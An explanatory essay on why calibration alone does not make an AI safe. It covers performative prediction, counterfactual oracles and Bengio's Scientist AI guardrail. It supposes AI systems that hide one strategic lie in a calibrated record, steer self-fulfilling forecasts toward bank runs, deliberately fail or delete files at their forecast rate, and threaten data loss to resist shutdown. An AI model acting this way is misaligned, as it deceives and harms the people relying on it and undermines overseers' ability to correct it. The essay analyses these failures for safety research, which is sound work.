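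One version of the reward also discouraged forecasts near 0% and 100%, which slightly distorts calibration. It added 0.4c(1 − c) to the usual reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the forecast and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is q, the forecast with the highest expected reward is then (q + 0.2)/1.4. An agent certain to fail would therefore get the highest reward by forecasting about 14%, and one certain to succeed by forecasting about 86%. Each version was trained only once, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

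Pooling forecasts from different steps can make discrimination look better than it is. Long attempts often end in failure, so the step number alone helps predict the outcome. In a related experiment on recorded attempts, Hathidara found that a formula using only the step number and the length of the reply had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86 in three environments, compared with 0.68 to 0.85 for the trained model's stated confidence. After Hathidara adjusted for step number and reply length, the trained model's confidence still predicted success, but the untrained model's confidence did little better than chance.

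The live agent mostly learned to recognise difficult tasks. From its first step it could predict which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts at one task and 10% at another, forecasts of 90% and 10% are calibrated on each input. These forecasts help a company decide which task to give the agent, but not when to interrupt an attempt that is going wrong.

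## What calibration leaves unprotected

A calibrated system's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. The argument for making calibration a safety requirement is that people who see those probabilities can tell when to rely on the system and when to check or override it, and so avoid harm.

Accurate claims do tend to prevent harm. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) points out that a false claim usually does damage whether or not people believe it. If an insurer's AI wrongly tells a patient that her policy doesn't cover an effective treatment, she may believe it and go without the treatment. If she has learned to distrust the AI, she loses the benefit of its true statements.

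But each step in the chain can fail. The probabilities may match observed frequencies only on average, so a particular claim can be badly wrong. A claim may match the outcome because announcing it caused the event, or because the system acted to make it true. And someone who knows a harm is likely may be unable to prevent it.

### One falsehood among true claims

Evans and colleagues describe a system that assigns 90% probability to each of ten statements, nine of them clearly true and one clearly false. The system is calibrated on average, but it misleads listeners slightly about the nine true statements and badly about the false one. It could also choose the false statement for its effect. Evans and colleagues compare this to a person who wins trust by being scrupulously honest and then tells one high-stakes lie.

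One such lie hardly changes a system's calibration record. Suppose a system has assigned 90% probability to 1,000 statements, of which 900 were true. If it now assigns 90% to a statement it knows to be false, the share of true statements falls to 89.91%. The calibration error is less than a tenth of a percentage point, far too small for an audit to detect.

Calibration on each input would rule out the lie, but nobody can test every input. *Multicalibration*, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a compromise that requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups. Suppose the program reviewer gives 1,000 programs a 90% chance of deleting nothing, and 900 of them delete nothing. If 100 of the programs come from one contractor and only 40 of those delete nothing, the reviewer is calibrated overall, but its estimate for the contractor's programs is 50 percentage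 points too high. Multicalibration rules out this error if the contractor's programs are one of the groups.

Testers can check calibration only in groups that contain enough claims. By the formula used earlier, they need 738 claims to estimate a group's frequency of correct claims to within 5 points at 95% confidence, and twenty yes-or-no features divide programs into more than a million groups. Testers can also miss a single lie within a listed group. If the group has 500 other claims at 90%, and 90% of those are correct, the lie changes the group's frequency by less than 0.2 points.

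Evans and colleagues suggest a check for rare, serious falsehoods. An automated examiner would ask follow-up questions about an answer, and the system would have to give its best guess each time and revise its answer when the evidence contradicted it. The system could still make mistakes, but it couldn't lie to defend them. They offer this as a starting point that further research may refine or reject.

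### Choosing which forecast comes true

Even exact calibration on each input leaves room to steer events, because a forecast that influences an event can have several self-consistent values. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

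p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts is exactly right once readers have reacted to it. The table applies the formula to these three forecasts and two others. Its last column gives the expected Brier score (lower is better).

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
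| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Suppose a run would cost depositors $100 million. The expected loss is $10 million if the newspaper publishes a 10% forecast and $90 million if it publishes a 90% forecast. Over 1,000 such banks, 10% forecasts lead to about 100 runs and 90% forecasts to about 900, yet both are perfectly calibrated. An AI that had come to favour bank runs could therefore cause hundreds of them without making a miscalibrated forecast.

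Training can give an AI a reason to favour them. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, so an honest forecast has the best expected score, provided the forecast can't affect the outcome. Most work on scoring rules assumes that it can't, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). In the bank example, the forecast does affect the outcome. The best expected score comes from announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run as likely as any forecast could make it.

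The incentive remains even if only one answer is self-consistent. Suppose the chance of an event is 60% plus a fifth of the published forecast. The only self-consistent forecast is 75%, but a forecast of 83% has a slightly better expected Brier score because it makes the event more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

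Machine learning researchers call this setting *performative prediction*, after a 2020 paper by Perdomo and co-authors. As Oesterheld and colleagues explain, a forecast is performatively optimal if it scores best after accounting for its own effects. A forecast is performatively stable if, given the outcomes it produces, no other forecast would score better. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones.

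Developers can look for a stable forecast by repeatedly retraining the AI on the outcomes of its last forecast. For the bank, a first forecast of 50% leads to 47.6%, then 44.6%, and eventually 10%. A first forecast of 70% leads to 71.8% and eventually 90%. This method doesn't reward the AI for choosing one stable forecast over another, but an unlucky first forecast can still make a bank run likely.

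Changing the scoring rule helps less. For yes-or-no questions with a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close to honest as they like. But any such rule must penalise errors far more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one half. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the rule still favours the highest or the lowest. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

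In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events. He constructed a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in his model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Another remedy is to reward an AI only for forecasts that can't influence anyone. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls an AI that only answers questions an oracle, and calls this design a counterfactual oracle. The oracle shuts down as soon as it answers. Usually people then read the answer, and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally a random event hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its forecast.

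Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true when read, but the network's training did not reward it for giving that forecast. Its error fell to zero only on forecasts that were hidden from people.

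This kind of error can be desirable in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the answers to be self-negating. Suppose an oracle predicts that a server has an 80% chance of failing if nobody acts, and the company replaces the server. The record then contains an 80% forecast of a failure that never happened. A calibration test that ignored the condition would count this useful warning as a mistake.

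The design only works for questions that an automatic system can score. For example, an oracle can't learn to predict whether a medical treatment will work unless doctors sometimes give the treatment after the oracle's answer has been hidden. The design can also fail if users ask a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer, because the first oracle might predict that they will do this and forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

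### Forecasts about the system's own conduct

A system that can act has a more direct way to make its forecasts come true. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 file-cleaning jobs for a company and, before each one, states its chance of deleting a file the company needs. If it worked carefully, it would delete such a file in 2% of jobs. Instead, it states 20% every time and uses random numbers to delete a needed file with a 20% chance on each job. At $1,000 per lost file, the expected damage rises from $20,000 to $200,000, but the agent is exactly calibrated on every job.

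Rewarding accurate forecasts can make an agent perform worse, because outcomes are easiest to predict when they are certain. Suppose an agent can complete a hard task at most 60% of the time. If it tries its best and forecasts 60%, its expected Brier score is 0.24. If it forecasts 0% and fails on purpose, it gets a perfect score of 0. Training on the Brier score alone would therefore favour deliberate failure.

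The reward that Wu and colleagues used avoids this problem. An agent that states its true chance of success q receives q² on average, so an agent with a 60% chance of success receives 0.36 for trying its best and 0 for failing on purpose. But the reward protects only against harms that the grader counts as failures. An agent that leaked customer data while completing a task would still receive the full reward if the grader checked only the task.

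Separating the forecast from the action also helps. Barkan and colleagues had models forecast and attempt tasks in separate runs, so a model attempting a task couldn't see its forecast and match it. But a model could still follow the same policy in both runs, such as always forecasting failure on a certain kind of task and then failing.

An agent can also do harm openly. If it says it is 99% likely to wipe a database tonight, and it is right, it is calibrated. The forecast prevents the loss only if someone reads it in time and can cut off the agent's access. An accurate forecast can even be a threat, such as "if you shut me down, there is a 95% chance that the database will be gone by morning". A calibrated system can also tell a criminal which of ten planned attacks is most likely to succeed.

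### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors have proposed the Scientist AI, a system meant to make accurate predictions without any goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they call a predictor honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Such a predictor's answers depend only on the initial assumptions, the data and the type of model, not on the effects of those answers.

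"Calibrated" here means matching the Bayesian posterior rather than observed frequencies. A calibrated predictor with poor data or initial assumptions can therefore give a 10% chance to something that happens half the time.

The developers would first label the training data to separate facts from claims. For example, one record would say that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The predictor would separately assign its own probability to the claim itself. The labels are meant to stop the predictor from imitating the people in its data, including their goals and deceptions. Bengio and his co-authors specify what the labelling has to achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

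#### Training without regard to consequences

The developers would then train the predictor on a fixed dataset. They could not reward it for the effects of its published predictions, or choose among versions by how well those predictions turned out, because that could favour versions that make their own forecasts come true. This rules out rewarding the predictor for answers that users like, which is a common way to train chatbots. Developers could include later outcomes in the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

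An example in the paper shows what this restriction is meant to prevent. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time. The chance that it moves right equals the predictor's published probability, as long as that probability is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in this range is exactly calibrated.

Suppose a predictor forecasts 75% whenever the marker is left of +10 and 25% whenever it is right of +10. In the long run, the marker spends about 93% of its time within two steps of +10, even though every forecast is correct.

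A predictor with no stake in the outcome would treat left and right symmetrically. If it gives 75% at −5, it must give 25% at +5, so it can't pull the marker towards +10 from both places. Bengio and his co-authors note that this symmetry doesn't prevent steering towards 0, because that steering is itself symmetric. They require symmetry of the training process rather than of every predictor it produces, since a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

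If a prediction affects its own truth, ordinary software around the predictor decides what to publish. The software looks for a number that the predictor would still give if told it was about to be published. For the bank, it would find 10%, 60% and 90%. It would then publish 10% under a written rule that people can audit, such as choosing the number with the lowest predicted harm. If no number passes this test, the software can publish one that comes close. The choice still affects what happens, but people can see who made it and why.

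#### The guardrail

The same software contains a guardrail that uses the predictor to estimate the chance of a specified harm with and without publishing an answer. It withholds the answer if publishing would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor. If the limit is a factor of two, for example, it withholds an answer that would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, which roughly triples the odds. It would also withhold an answer that raised the chance from one in a million to three in a million, so it is much better suited to rare harms than a fixed tolerance of 25 percentage points.

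Small increases can still add up. Ten answers that each multiply the odds of harm by 1.5 would all pass, but together they could raise the chance of harm from 1% to about 37%. Bengio and his co-authors therefore assume separately that the total increase would stay within an acceptable limit if the predictor matched the posterior exactly. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false in a medical emergency.

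#### What the theorem assumes

The guardrail fails if the predictor itself underestimates the harm. The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose guarded answers would still raise the odds of harm too far, as judged by the exact posterior:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Untrained predictors are grouped by their overall distance from the posterior, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Nobody can compute either number directly, so the theorem is only as strong as the arguments that both are small.

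The argument about R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one of the paper's examples, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each user. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of predictors would make all 10,000 errors. This calculation is an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

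It matters a lot whether a predictor's errors are independent from one message to the next. Suppose 1% of predictors fail to recognise one kind of emotional manipulation. A chatbot that used it in every message could get all 10,000 messages past that 1% of predictors. The paper accepts that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but argues that it should be rare because it would conflict with the rest of what the predictor has learned.

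The argument about C is that training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared a feature that it rewards.

The theorem covers only harm that comes from hidden goals in the predictor. It excludes deliberate misuse and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Bengio and his co-authors also exclude manipulated training data, queries written to fool the system, groups of interacting predictors, and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. The last exclusion matters because they expect people to use the predictor inside such agents.

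#### Objections and replies

Bengio and his co-authors respond to the objection that any capable system trained to predict well might learn to make the world more predictable. They reply that training never rewards a prediction for its effects, and that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-term plan harder to carry out. This answers the worry that training would reward the predictor for steering the world, but it doesn't rule out a predictor that acquires a goal by accident. For that case, they rely on C and R being small.

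Another objection is that a predictor may contain information that its answers omit. To reduce this risk, the system can write out the intermediate claims behind a prediction and assign a probability to each. A false prediction then needs supporting claims that people can inspect and that training penalises for inconsistency. The paper calls this only a partial solution, since the predictor might hold beliefs that it can't express in words.

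A third objection is that useful AI systems have to run experiments, search for information and use tools, so a pure predictor couldn't compete. The reply is that the surrounding software can do these things under rules people can audit. But if developers trained the predictor on the results of its own actions, training would again reward it for steering events, and the safety argument would no longer apply.

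The claim that dangerous predictors are rare is partly testable. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar overall error. Finding many would refute the claim, but a search that found none might have missed them.
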